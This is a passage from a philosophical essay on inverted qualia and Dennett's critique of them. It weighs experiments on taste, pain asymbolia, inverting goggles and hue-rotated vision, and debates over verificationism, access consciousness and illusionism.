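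The mice had learned these tasks while they still liked sweet things. If they had been using pleasantness as a clue, their accuracy would have collapsed along with their preferences, but it did not. So mice can recognise sweetness without liking it, much as Chase claims to recognise the coffee he no longer likes.

Dennett could accept all this. Going to the left-hand spout is a reaction, and the mice had kept it. He never supposed the cauliflower pill would stop him from telling cauliflower from chocolate cake. The task also allowed only two answers, so a mouse would still have gone left if sugar now tasted only roughly as it used to, because the other spout was for tastes even less like the old taste of sugar.

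The result is more awkward for Dennett's 2015 claim about sweetness, which he discussed alongside the cuteness of babies. If sweetness were only our urge to eat honey and our expectation of that urge, it should disappear when the urge does. In mice it doesn't, and many people who can't stand sweet drinks still find them sweet. So if the taste of honey does consist of reactions, they must include others, such as telling honey from salt and matching it with sugar.

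Human brains also seem to process a taste's identity and its pleasantness separately, though perhaps less cleanly. According to *Distinct representations of basic taste qualities in human gustatory cortex*, patterns of activity in the insula, which contains the taste cortex, depended on which taste people were given and not on how pleasant they found it. But *As Soon as You Taste It* suggests that people may judge whether a taste is pleasant before they finish identifying it, and that this could help them tell tastes apart.

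Researchers have also swapped tastes. The review *Neuroscience of taste* describes mice engineered so that the nerve fibres for sweetness connected to bitter receptors, and those for bitterness to sweet receptors. The mice preferred bitter solutions to sweet ones. This is about as close as a laboratory has come to inverting an animal's qualia, and a simple test with two drinking bottles could detect the change.

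### Pain that does not matter

Pain is a harder case than taste, because many people would say that a pain nobody minds isn't really a pain. Yet a few people with brain damage say they feel pain but aren't distressed by it, a condition called pain asymbolia. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel named it in 1928, when they described a woman who hardly reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, she could tell sharp from blunt equally well all over her body, and the medical literature contains only about thirty such cases.

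Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988), in *Asymbolia for pain*, described six patients with pain asymbolia. All six had damage on one side of the brain that included the insula. In a passage that Gerrans (2024) quotes in *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*, they report that the patients did not pull away from painful stimuli or threatening gestures, and that five also ignored verbal threats. The patients also seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. Berthier and colleagues suggested that the damage had cut the connections between the areas that register sensations and the limbic system, which is involved in emotion.

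Klein and Duval (2023), in *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?*, compare two explanations of pain asymbolia. The philosopher Nikola Grahek thought that ordinary pain has a sensory part and an emotional part, and that patients with asymbolia have only the sensory part. Klein thinks that their pain is the same as anyone's, but that they have stopped caring about their bodies. He points out that doctors have also described such patients as indifferent to loud noises and oncoming trucks.

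If Klein is right, the patients' experience is the same and they have changed, as Chase claims of himself. In Grahek's explanation, the experience itself has lost something, which is closer to what Chase's wife said. But Grahek also thinks that what remains is recognisably pain, as a realist who believes in a core quality would expect. Dennett could reply that patients who call it pain and can say where it is have kept those reactions and lost others.

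It isn't certain that doctors have described asymbolia correctly. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, tested a man called Roger. A viral infection had destroyed all of his amygdala, 90 per cent of his insula and 99 per cent of his anterior cingulate cortex, which scientists have also linked to the unpleasantness of pain. If pain were unpleasant only when these areas were intact, Roger should not have minded it. The researchers put his hand in circulating water at 0°C four times, and each time asked him to keep it there as long as he could. He lasted 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men, who were mostly much younger. His pain ratings reached the top of the scale in three of the four trials. Feinstein and colleagues also wrote that nobody had replicated the finding of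 asymbolia after damage to the insula. However, *Pain Perception and Modulation*, a more recent review, still lists asymbolia as a possible result of such damage.

Gerrans also doubts that pain divides neatly into a sensation and a feeling about it. Some people with chronic pain have had lobotomies, which cut the connections between the front of the brain and areas involved in distress. Afterwards, these patients said that the pain was as intense as ever but no longer troubled them. Yet they flinched from painful stimuli as much as before, or more. So even two reactions to pain, minding it and flinching from it, can separate.

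Some patients show the reverse of asymbolia. *Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion* (1999) reports on a 57-year-old man who, after a stroke, felt the unpleasantness of pain without the sensation when researchers applied laser pulses to his skin. *Pain behavior without pain sensation* (Hagiwara, Garcia-Larrea and colleagues, 2020) describes four people with epilepsy who behaved during seizures as if they were in pain but reported no pain.

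The stroke patient's case is a problem for the view that the sensation is the core of pain and the unpleasantness only a reaction to it, because he had no sensation to react to. A realist can say that unpleasantness is a second quale, which normally accompanies the sensation but can occur alone. But then the unpleasantness of a pain is part of how the pain seems, and Chase's wife was right to tell him that adding a dislike to an experience changes it.

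### Does the world turn the right way up again?

Goggles change what reaches the eye, and the wearer has to adjust. *The world is upside down*, a history of the goggle experiments at Innsbruck, describes how Stratton fitted lenses into a short tube to turn his view upside down. At first, tables, chairs and his own feet seemed to be in the wrong place. He reported that by the sixth day he saw the world the right way up.

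Ivo Kohler and others at Innsbruck later had people wear mirrors that turned the view upside down. Between 1947 and 1954, five people each wore them for between five days and two weeks, and learned to do things like cycle and ski with them on. From about the third day, an object might look upside down at one moment and upright at another, depending on its surroundings.

In a study published in 1999, neurophysiologists in Frankfurt had four men in their twenties wear prisms or mirrors that made the world look upside down for six to ten days. The men were walking without a stick by the third day, and they later rode bicycles and found their way through a crowded department store, though none of them said at any point that the world looked the right way up again. Dennett thought that people who had adapted might have no answer if asked whether their visual field had turned back up, but these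 men did have one, at least after a week or so.

Besides taking the men's own reports, the researchers measured how fast the men read ordinary print and upside-down print, which the mirrors turned the right way up. The men read ordinary print more slowly for as long as they wore the mirrors. The researchers also used a shading illusion. People tend to assume that light comes from above, so a disc that is bright at the top looks like a bump, and one that is bright at the bottom looks like a hollow. Three of the four men saw bumps and hollows the wrong way round throughout, and the fourth became inconsistent from the fifth day. Brain scans found no change in the layout of the visual cortex.

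This weakens Dennett's example. He had supposed that the men would have adapted so thoroughly that nothing was left to settle the matter, but they had adapted little besides their movements. The findings still do not support the idea of an "up" that has nothing to do with reactions, because reading speed and judgements about bumps are reactions too, and these had not adapted. To test Dennett's claim properly, someone would have to wear the goggles until all these measurements were back to normal, and then say how things looked.

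Degenaar (2014), who wore glasses that swapped left and right, argues in *Through the inverting glass* that the question has seemed puzzling because people think of seeing as having a picture in the head, which must be either one way round or the other. On Degenaar's account, seeing where things are involves several relations between looking and moving, and the glasses bring these into conflict. We can then work out what has adapted by analysing those relations more closely. This position is close to Dennett's.

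### Blue tomatoes

Grush, Jaswal and colleagues ran the first study of whether people adapt to swapped colours, published in 2015 as *Visual Adaptation to a Remapped Spectrum*. Participants saw only video from a camera on a bicycle helmet, shown on goggles sealed against the face. A laptop shifted every hue in the video a third of the way round the colour circle, so that red things looked blue, blue things looked green and green things looked red. Rick Grush wore the gear for several hours a day for a week. Justin Knoepfler wore it for six days without a break, sleeping in a blindfold and showering in the dark.

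Things usually look much the same colour when the lighting changes, which psychologists call colour constancy. Both men lost it when they put the gear on. When Grush switched on his office light, which normally made no visible difference, everything in the room changed hue, and a wooden block changed colour as he turned it in his hand. These effects disappeared within a few days. When Knoepfler took the gear off, he had lost constancy for normal colours, and he spent several minutes flicking a light switch and marvelling at changes that nobody else in the room could see. His normal constancy came back within hours.

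The hues did not adapt, and tomatoes still looked blue to both men at the end. This counts against the philosopher Alva Noë's "enactive" theory of colour, on which seeing a colour is a matter of knowing how a surface's appearance changes as the viewer moves and as the light varies. Through the goggles, a tomato still changed in the ways that red things do, so the theory implies that it should have come to look red once the wearers had learned the pattern. The theory does, however, predict the return of colour constancy.

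Dennett faces less difficulty than Noë because he also counts names, memories and feelings as reactions. Six days may be too short to change such lifelong habits. The researchers tried to measure whether the men were relearning their colour words, but got no reliable result. They did find that one link between objects and colours had weakened. People who adjust a picture of a banana until it looks grey usually go a little too far towards blue, because they expect bananas to be yellow. Before the experiment, Knoepfler overshot by about 3.5 per cent on average, and after adapting he overshot by about 0.5 per cent.

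In Block's version of the inversion story, strawberries must go on looking green for years after the person has learned to call them red. The blue tomatoes support only the beginning of that story. They show that a changed colour can survive some adaptation, but Grush and Knoepfler still had most of their old reactions to blue. The study had only two subjects, both of whom had helped to plan it, and Grush and colleagues call their results preliminary.

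The visual system can adapt to a plain tint, but it seems unable to adapt to a rotation of hues. According to *Visual mode switching learned through repeated adaptation to color*, people who wore red glasses for five one-hour periods a day saw the world as less and less reddish during each hour, and after some days it looked less reddish as soon as they put the glasses on. In *An investigation of perceptual experience in hue-rotated Altered Reality*, Konakanchi, Bosten and colleagues (2025) had people go about everyday activities for four hours in a headset that rotated all the hues. Afterwards, the wearers chose much the same lights as pure yellow and pure blue as before, and they sorted coloured chips under different lighting just as consistently.

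The rotated colours affected how people felt. Konakanchi and colleagues' participants found oddly coloured food repellent and had some sense that their surroundings were not real. Grush and colleagues found that the change of colour affected their two subjects' judgements of how food looked differently from their judgements of how people looked, and the men adapted to these effects differently too. Dennett's Mr Clapgras also found food revolting, but he could still sort colours as before, whereas these people's feelings changed because their colours had changed. So disgust at blue food depends on the processing of its colour. Dennett can agree, since he thinks a detector in the brain has to respond before any urges arise, but he would deny that a blue quale comes between the detector and the disgust.

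### Losing colours, or only their names

Dennett used real patients to argue that we cannot tell which reactions an experience can lose and still be the same experience. One was a man who saw only greys on his left. Antonio Damasio and colleagues reported in 1980 that he could name the colour of an object as soon as part of it crossed to the right. It seems obvious that he had lost his colour qualia on the left.

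In 1966, Norman Geschwind and Michael Fusillo described a man who could sort colours but could not name them or pick out a colour when he heard its name. He could still say what colour a named object usually is and match colours with pictures of objects. When they asked him to name a colour, he never simply said that he didn't know. He seems to have kept his colour qualia and lost only the link between colours and words.

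Dennett says that once we know about this second man, we notice that nobody tested whether Damasio's patient could sort colours on the left. If he could, someone might argue that his colour experience there was intact and only his reports were wrong. Anyone who finds this absurd is treating what a patient says as decisive. Dennett thinks they must then rule out in advance a condition he calls "color-vision hypochondria", in which someone complains of faded colours but passes every test.

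Other patients are harder to classify. In 1974 John Meadows described a man who complained that everything looked black or grey, but called a bright red object "a dirty smudgy red". With duller colours, he guessed right about half the time. A woman in Damasio's study woke one morning in 1977 to find that colours looked "drained out". She had to ask her husband what to wear, and eight weeks later she could no longer recognise his face.

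Later research shows that Dennett was right to ask for more tests. In the 1990s Charles Heywood, Alan Cowey and colleagues studied a man known as M.S., who said he saw only greys and could not sort colours. Yet he could detect the border between two patches that differed only in colour. Part of his brain still responded to differences in wavelength, but that was not enough for him to see the colours.

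The case of M.S. could support either side. A realist will say M.S. had lost the qualia and kept some unconscious processing, as people with blindsight do. Dennett will say that detecting a border is one reaction among many, and that M.S. had lost most of the others, including the ability to say what he saw. Both descriptions are plausible because he had lost so much at once. Geschwind and Fusillo's patient is a clearer case, and it slightly favours the realists. Few people would say he had lost his experience of colour just because he could not name colours, so people do treat some reactions as more central than others. Dennett accepts this but says philosophers disagree about which reactions are central.

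### What could favour either side

Realists usually think of a quale as a single thing that causes many reactions. If they are right, there should be a place in the brain where damage removes all the reactions to a taste or colour together, while damage further along removes them one at a time. The sweet patch in a mouse's cortex looks a little like such a place. Activating it with light makes a mouse lick eagerly and report a sweet taste, and silencing it impairs recognition. If researchers found such a place for every taste and colour, this would support Block's view that a quale is a brain state with effects of its own. Dennett's position would be stronger if almost any combination of reactions could be lost while the others remained, and the reactions had no common source. The colour patients suggest this, as do the brain-stem reactions that persist in animals without a cortex.

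Another test would be to check whether liking affects which tastes seem alike. People who had temporarily lost their liking for sweet things could compare a wide range of tastes. If sugar's similarity to other tastes had changed, perhaps making it seem closer to plain water, that would support the beer drinker, who thinks that a change in enjoyment is a change in taste. If their comparisons stayed exactly the same, that would support Chase. Researchers can run a version of this test on mice by measuring how readily they treat a new taste as sweet. Wang and colleagues did not do this with silenced mice, which only had to sort each taste into one of two groups.

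Even the clearest result of this kind would not show that a quale can change while every reaction stays the same. In all these studies, researchers can tell whether something has changed only from reactions, such as a mouse going to a spout or a person saying that tomatoes look blue. A realist who believes in a quality beyond all such reactions has to defend it without experiments.

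## Whether a difference no one could detect makes sense

Dennett thinks that a quality which no experiment could reveal, and which its owner could not notice either, does not exist. His critics most often object that only a verificationist could draw this conclusion. They take him to reason roughly as follows:

1. If two people reacted alike in every way but had inverted qualia, neither they nor any scientist could ever tell.
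2. If nobody could ever tell whether two people differ in some respect, they do not differ in it.
3. So two people who react alike in every way do not have inverted qualia.

Shoemaker and Block can reject the first step, because they think a scientist with the right theory might find the difference in the neurons. Traditional realists accept that step but reject the second. They say that what exists does not depend on what anyone can find out. For example, nobody will ever know what a certain fisherman ate for breakfast one morning in the year 900, but there is a fact about it.

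The fisherman is not quite a fair comparison, since he knew what he was eating and anyone who looked in the pot would have known too, whereas no one could detect a quale that even its owner couldn't. Still, few philosophers now defend the second step as a general principle. The positivists never found a version that ruled out the claims they disliked without also ruling out parts of science, and it is hard to see what evidence could count for or against the principle itself.

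Dennett has invited the charge of verificationism. In *Quining Qualia* he describes the result of his surgery cases as "an intensification" of the verificationist argument against qualia, and in *Consciousness Explained* he says he is ready to "come out of the closet as some sort of verificationist". Responding to concerns in three essays on that book that he was sliding back towards behaviourism, Dennett (1993) wrote in *Caveat Emptor* that positivism at its best was full of subtle qualifications, and that behaviourist psychologists had "bought the tabloid version".

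### How much of the argument needs the principle

*Quining Qualia* mostly doesn't need the second step. It argues against qualia understood as things people know directly, and its central dilemma leaves people no better placed than scientists to say whether their qualia have changed. If a quale has to be something its owner knows, a quale its owner could never detect is impossible by definition. But the argument doesn't apply to realists who, like Block, give up the claim that people know their qualia directly.

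Dennett tries to shift the burden of proof to anyone who appeals to private, subjective properties, who must first show that they are not making a mistake. He thinks we may treat concepts, unlike people, as guilty until proven innocent. His precedent is élan vital, the life force that supposedly distinguished living things from dead matter, which no biologist would now mention without a defence.

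The precedent of élan vital only partly helps Dennett. Biologists could drop élan vital because they had explained growth and reproduction without it. Realists think qualia are what needs explaining, not something invented to explain experience. In an exchange reprinted as *John Searle and Daniel Dennett on Consciousness*, the philosopher John Searle wrote that the feeling of pain is part of the data and that Dennett "denies the existence of the data". Searle also thought that dispositions to behave are effects of the experience, not part of it. Williams and Barwich (2025), in *Science as Intuition Pump*, say that critics sometimes mistake Dennett for someone who dismisses first-person intuition. He does treat intuitions as data, but he thinks they show what people believe about their experience.

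The philosopher Joseph Levine objected that a theory must explain conscious experiences themselves, not only people's judgements about them. In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) replied by considering cases where experience and judgement don't match. If you have an experience but no belief about it, you don't suspect that you have it, so it is as hidden from you as it is from the scientist. If you believe in an experience that you are not having, the belief is what needs explaining. So a scientist who starts from people's beliefs leaves out nothing that those people know about.

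Dennett's reply passes over the ordinary case, in which you have the experience and are right about it. Levine can say that in this case, explaining your belief about the experience would explain only half of what happened. The reply shows that a science of consciousness can safely start with beliefs, but not that there is nothing else to explain.

Levine agreed that if sincerely thinking something seems pink to you is the same as its really seeming pink, there is nothing left to argue about. Dennett admitted that in *Consciousness Explained* he had merely asserted to Otto that they are the same, and he now offered a reason. Levine had described the problem as how information about an experience reaches a subject who "has access" to it. Dennett argued that this assumes a "Cartesian Theater", an imaginary place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner spectator. He thinks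 the spectator's work is spread across the brain, so there is nobody inside for things to "really seem" pink to before the brain has judged them pink.

Eric Lormond replied that a believer in the Theater can answer Dennett's argument in many ways. Dennett conceded that he could not rebut them all, and that he probably couldn't show that everyone who posits qualia contradicts themselves. He had claimed to prove empirically that there is no Theater, not that one is impossible. To illustrate how there could be one, he imagines an ordinary-sized man, Sam, sitting in the head of a giant puppet and steering it among the giants of *Gulliver's Travels*. The puppet would have a Theater, with Sam as its audience. But we know from anatomy that our own heads contain no such control room, and Sam's brain must also work without one unless it contains a still smaller Sam.

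If this is right, some questions about qualia have no answer, even for someone who knows everything. Dennett's analogy is the question of exactly when the British Empire learned of the treaty that ended the War of 1812. A historian might have all the evidence about when each letter reached each important office and still be unable to name the day, because no fact about empires determines which arrival counts. Dennett calls the insistence that such questions must have answers, even if nobody could discover them from any possible point of view, "hysterical realism."

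This is a better defence than the second step, because it depends on how brains work and not on a theory of meaning. But it works only if consciousness is spread through the brain as news was spread through the Empire. Block's X-oscillations happen in one area of the visual cortex, and he doesn't think other parts of the brain have to receive them for the experience to occur.

### First-person operationalism

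Dennett does accept a verificationist rule about one subject, the contents of a person's own consciousness. He calls it first-person operationalism. An operationalist takes a concept to mean no more than the procedures for applying it, so length, for example, is whatever rulers measure. Dennett's rule is that "if the subject can't report it, it isn't part of the subject's consciousness".

An illusion of movement illustrates Dennett's rule. A red disc flashes on the left of a screen, and then a green disc flashes on the right. With the right timing, people see a single disc cross the screen and turn green on the way. The brain had no information about the green disc until it appeared, so it must have supplied the middle of the journey afterwards. Perhaps people consciously saw a red disc and then a green one, with nothing between them, and the brain immediately rewrote the memory. Dennett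 calls this the Orwellian story, after the rewriting of history in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Or perhaps the brain delayed conscious experience until it had made up the middle, and people consciously saw only the moving disc. People would report the same thing on either story, so under Dennett's rule there is no difference between them. The two accounts of how Chase recovered from his taste surgery follow the same pattern over a longer time.

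Robert Van Gulick held that there could be a fact about an experience that nobody could ever detect, because the experience was too brief for the subject to form a belief about it or report it. Rosenthal wanted to keep the rest of Dennett's theory but drop the rule against such facts. He said that on the Orwellian story, the first sensation was conscious, but so briefly that it had no noticeable mental effects and left no memory.

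Dennett compares the idea of an undetectable difference with a claim about fame. Suppose someone says that a man achieved fame, but it was too brief to have any effects, and that he attracted no attention and everyone forgot him when he died. Unless "fame" has some technical meaning, the speaker has contradicted himself.

The comparison works if consciousness is like fame, which consists of its effects on other people. But it makes sense to say that a man had a bruise so slight that neither he nor anyone else noticed it, and Van Gulick's brief experience makes sense to anyone who thinks experiences are more like bruises. In *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, Dennett says that information becoming available throughout the brain is consciousness, not a cause of it. If so, his rule needs no general theory of meaning to support it. But someone who rejects this account has no independent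 reason to accept the rule.

Rosenthal offered some evidence: the fleeting sights and sounds at the edge of attention. It seems they must be conscious, because we would notice if they vanished. Dennett doubts we would. Change blindness suggests we might not, and patients with Anton's syndrome have gone blind without realising it.

### Phenomenal and access consciousness

Block thinks Dennett's rule applies to only one of two things people call consciousness. Block defines *phenomenal consciousness* as experience itself, or what it is like to see, smell or be in pain. A state is *access-conscious* if its content is available for free use in reasoning and controlling action. The main sign of access in people is the ability to report the state, but Block doesn't require this, so a dog that guides its movements by what it sees also has access. People with blindsight lack this kind of access to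 what they guess correctly, because they can use the information only after someone prompts them to guess.

The distinction between access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness allows for a hidden inversion. Invert and Nonvert could have the same access to information about a tomato, and so reason and act alike, while what it is like to see the tomato differed. Anyone who denies that one kind of consciousness can differ without the other must also deny that such an inversion is possible.

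Dennett denies that phenomenal consciousness can occur without access. He argues that Block cannot distinguish phenomenal consciousness from phenomenal *un*consciousness without appealing to access, because an experience has to be an experience for someone. Itches and aromas, he says, can't "just hang around being conscious without being conscious to anyone". If he is right, Block must specify how much access is enough. The part of an anaesthetised monkey's brain that moves its eyes may still respond to the borders between colours, but hardly anyone would conclude that the monkey consciously sees colours. Dennett thinks the monkey lacks "cerebral celebrity", his name for the widespread influence on memory, speech and action that some contents gain at the expense of others.

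Block could accept that every experience belongs to someone without accepting that its owner must be able to use it. Dennett's monkey illustrates how hard it is to say where consciousness begins, but Dennett faces the same difficulty, since influence on the rest of the brain comes in degrees, and he is willing to live with it. He points out that a snake strikes a mouse by sight or heat, tracks it by smell and finds its head by touch, and that it follows the scent trail even if the mouse dies in front of its eyes. He doubts that the whole snake, as opposed to its parts, has access to anything, and he thinks it isn't obvious that being a python is like anything. Block says we should not take seriously the suggestion that infants or early humans ate and saw without its being like anything for them. Dennett replies that this dismisses his theory without a hearing.

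Dennett also thinks that Block has the order of judgement and quality wrong. As with the cuteness of babies, he puts the judgement first and treats any seeming quality as its effect. The eye converts light into nerve impulses, and he sees no reason to think that the brain ever converts them back into colour. He imagines a drone with a safety device that stops it from firing at anything marked with a red cross. The device works on a stream of digits, and a colour screen inside the drone would add weight without helping the device work.

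The moving disc that turns green supports Dennett, since the brain must have identified the green disc before anyone could seem to see the colour change halfway across. So do the blurry words in Block's language test, which probably looked blurry because he found them hard to read. But these cases show that brain processes can shape an experience, which Block already believes. Block can also agree with the drone example that the brain contains no inner paint. If a quale is a pattern of nerve impulses, nothing has to turn the impulses back into colour.

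### The perfect experiment

Some neuroscientists have built Block's distinction into their theories. Victor Lamme, for example, thinks that signals passing back and forth between visual areas are enough for a conscious experience, even if the rest of the brain makes no use of it. People who see nine to twelve letters for an instant can name only some of them, but if a cue then marks the few they should name, they can name all of those. Lamme and Block infer that people are conscious of every letter but have access to only a few.

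Cohen and Dennett (2011), in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function*, think that people store the letters unconsciously until the cue directs attention to them. In one version of the test, the experimenters sometimes replaced letters with shapes that merely resembled them, and people still claimed to have seen only letters. This suggests that people overestimate how much they see.

Cohen and Dennett also describe a "perfect experiment", which no real surgeon could perform. Surgeons cut the connections between a patient's colour areas and the higher parts of the brain, but leave the activity in those areas exactly as it was. When shown a red apple, the patient recognises it, because shape is unaffected, but says that it has no colour. Red also no longer makes the patient tense, as it used to. According to theories like Lamme's, the patient still consciously experiences red. Cohen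 and Dennett ask what could refute such a theory if this denial can't. They conclude that any theory that separates experience from all its functions lies outside science.

Even if they are right that science can't study such experiences, it doesn't follow that the experiences don't exist. That conclusion requires something like the second step again. The argument also proves less about inverted colours than about missing ones, because their patient at least denies seeing red, whereas a person with inverted colours whose reactions matched everyone else's would have nothing unusual to report.

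Johannes Fahrenfort and Lamme replied in the same journal in 2012, and their title, *A true science of consciousness explains phenomenology*, states their main objection. Block had already defended a different standard in 2007, on which scientists should look for the theory that best explains all the evidence, including what people report about their experiences, and may then believe what it implies about cases where nobody can report anything.

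Cohen and Dennett seem to need this kind of reasoning themselves. They say that a patient who is awake but completely paralysed is conscious, because attention and memory still work. Nobody could confirm this by asking the patient, so they rely on a theory that works for people who can answer. Lamme could defend his claim about the isolated colour areas in the same way. But the paralysed patient would agree with Cohen and Dennett's theory if the paralysis lifted, whereas the patient who reports seeing no colours has already disagreed with Lamme's.

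### Laverne and Shirley

John Gibbons rejects one kind of inversion without relying on verificationism, functionalism or any theory of the brain. Gibbons (2005), in *Qualia: They're Not What They Seem*, asks whether fire hydrants could seem to Laverne, as far as their colour is concerned, the way grass seems to Shirley. He allows that their eyes or brains may differ. Then he argues that the supposition contradicts itself:

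1. Laverne and Shirley learned the word "red" from things of the same colour and use it for that colour, so they mean the same by it.
2. In doubtful lighting, each says, "I do not know what colour fire hydrants really are, but they seem red to me." Each is sincere, so each believes that hydrants seem red to her.
3. People can be right about how things seem to them, and neither woman is worse placed than anyone else. So hydrants do seem red to both.
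4. So hydrants seem the same way to both women and, by the same reasoning, so does grass.
5. Grass and hydrants seem different to each of them. So hydrants do not seem to Laverne the way grass seems to Shirley.

The weak point is the fourth step. A French newspaper and an English one can both report that it rained in Paris, using different words. Similarly, both women's experiences might represent the hydrant as red by means of different qualia. Block distinguishes an experience's qualia from what it represents, and counts looking red as part of what it represents.

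Gibbons replies that even if qualia are different from the ways things seem, the two are so similar that most people never separate them. People who find inverted qualia plausible usually find inverted seemings just as plausible, and he thinks they are wrong about inverted seemings. So they need an independent reason to trust their intuition about qualia, though he leaves open whether one exists.

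According to a familiar argument, if you hallucinate a red rock, the redness is not in the world and so must be in your mind. He also doubts this argument, because the same reasoning implies that there is a rock in your mind.

Gibbons uses Block's Inverted Earth to argue that the way things seem can change without your noticing. After many years there, your word "red" means green. When you say that hydrants seem red to you, you are right, but you now mean that they seem green. Under Dennett's rule for consciousness, however, a change that you could never report would not be a change in your consciousness.

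Dennett imagines two identical robots that store colours as numbers, and sends one of them to Inverted Earth with the inverting lenses. Everything Block says about you and your twin is then true of the robots. The numbers inside them match, although they stand for opposite colours in the world. If robots have no qualia, Dennett argues, the story can't show that qualia are needed to explain it. Block might reply that in people, what stays the same is a quale. Since Block thinks qualia may be brain states, he and Dennett would then disagree mostly about what to call it.

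### Frankish's three kinds of qualia

Frankish, who extends Dennett's attack, distinguished three kinds of qualia in *Qualia: The real thing* (2007), a guest post on Schwitzgebel's blog. "Classic" qualia have the traditional features, such as being intrinsic and indescribable. "Zero" qualia are whatever properties of experiences dispose us to judge that those experiences have classic qualia. "Diet" qualia are the modest kind that many realists now defend. Frankish wrote that he understood the classic and zero kinds but suspected that the diet kind had no content of its own.

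In *Quining diet qualia*, Frankish (2012) argues that nothing phenomenal remains once we strip qualia of their classic features. Suppose a realist who claims to believe only in diet qualia, the supposed remainder, says that coffee has a certain feel for Chase. Could that feel change while all of Chase's dispositions to react and judge stayed the same? If so, the feel begins to look private and intrinsic again, and if not, nothing seems to distinguish it from the dispositions.

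Block thinks that the feel of an experience could change while the dispositions stayed the same, but that brain science might discover the change, so the feel isn't private. His position doesn't fit either answer comfortably. Frankish can ask what makes the brain state that science finds a *feel* and not just another fact about neurons. A realist who answers "what it is like to be in it" is using the same phrase that Frankish was asking about.

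In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, Schwitzgebel thinks this demand is excessive. He thinks the concept is too basic to break into simpler ones, and that defining it by its causal role would beg the question against people who dispute what that role is. Synonyms don't help either, because Frankish's challenge applies to each of them. Schwitzgebel instead defines the concept by examples. The positive examples include feeling a sharp pain and having a tune in your head, and the negative ones include the release of growth hormone in your body. He takes phenomenal consciousness to be the obvious feature that the positive examples share and the negative ones lack.

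Introducing a word through examples seems reasonable, and it shows that a realist about qualia need not start from the classic features. But it gives little help to the inverted-qualia hypothesis. A hidden inversion requires a feature that is independent of people's reactions, and examples can pick out a feature without showing whether it is independent in this way.

Frankish defends illusionism, the view that experiences seem to have phenomenal properties but do not. Katalin Balog, a critic, writes in *Illusionism's discontent* that he presents it as the least unattractive of three positions. He rejects the other two, that consciousness takes us beyond the physical world and that qualia are real but physical. Dennett supported him and argued that illusionism should be the default theory until research rules it out.

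The usual objection to illusionism is that an illusion is an experience, so a person who seems to feel pain does feel it. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, accepts that people have conscious experiences. He thinks it is an open question whether these experiences involve phenomenal properties or only the illusion of them, and that his opponents assume the answer. He compares our concept of a feel with a solid object that looks, from one angle, like an impossible triangle. The visual system represents something that could not exist, but it is responding to a real object. Frankish admits that illusionists can so far offer only vague sketches of how the brain produces the illusion of feeling. François Kammerer, who is sympathetic to the view, adds that this illusion is unlike others because people find it hard even to understand how it could be an illusion.

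Other philosophers would rather stop using the vocabulary of qualia. Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, points out that terms such as "qualia", "phenomenal property" and "what-it's-like-ness" are defined through one another. He considers a "quietism" that neither affirms nor denies that qualia exist. Peter Hacker argues in *Is There Anything it is Like to be a Bat?* that "there is something it is like" to have an experience is a grammatical muddle. He accepts that we can ask what it was like to see again after an operation, and that the answer might be "wonderful". But he says this describes the person's attitude, and most experiences, such as seeing a lamp post, produce no attitude. Hacker therefore objects to the question about qualia because it is confused, not because evidence is lacking. Dennett later regretted using the phrase without making clear that he rejected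 what it presupposes.

A realist can give up the phrase and still ask whether tomatoes look to Invert the way grass looks to Nonvert. That question is harder to dismiss on grounds of grammar, because "looks" is an ordinary word and people often compare how things look.

Shabasson (2024) raises a different difficulty in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*. He says most realists think consciousness has two parts, an experience that is like something for its subject and the subject's awareness of what it is like. He examines four accounts of this kind and argues that each is incoherent. The link between the two parts brings back Dennett's dilemma about inverted qualia. If Invert's awareness could stay the same while her experience changed, she would not really know how tomatoes look to her. If it could not, a change in her experience would also change what she thinks, and that ought to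 show in something she does.
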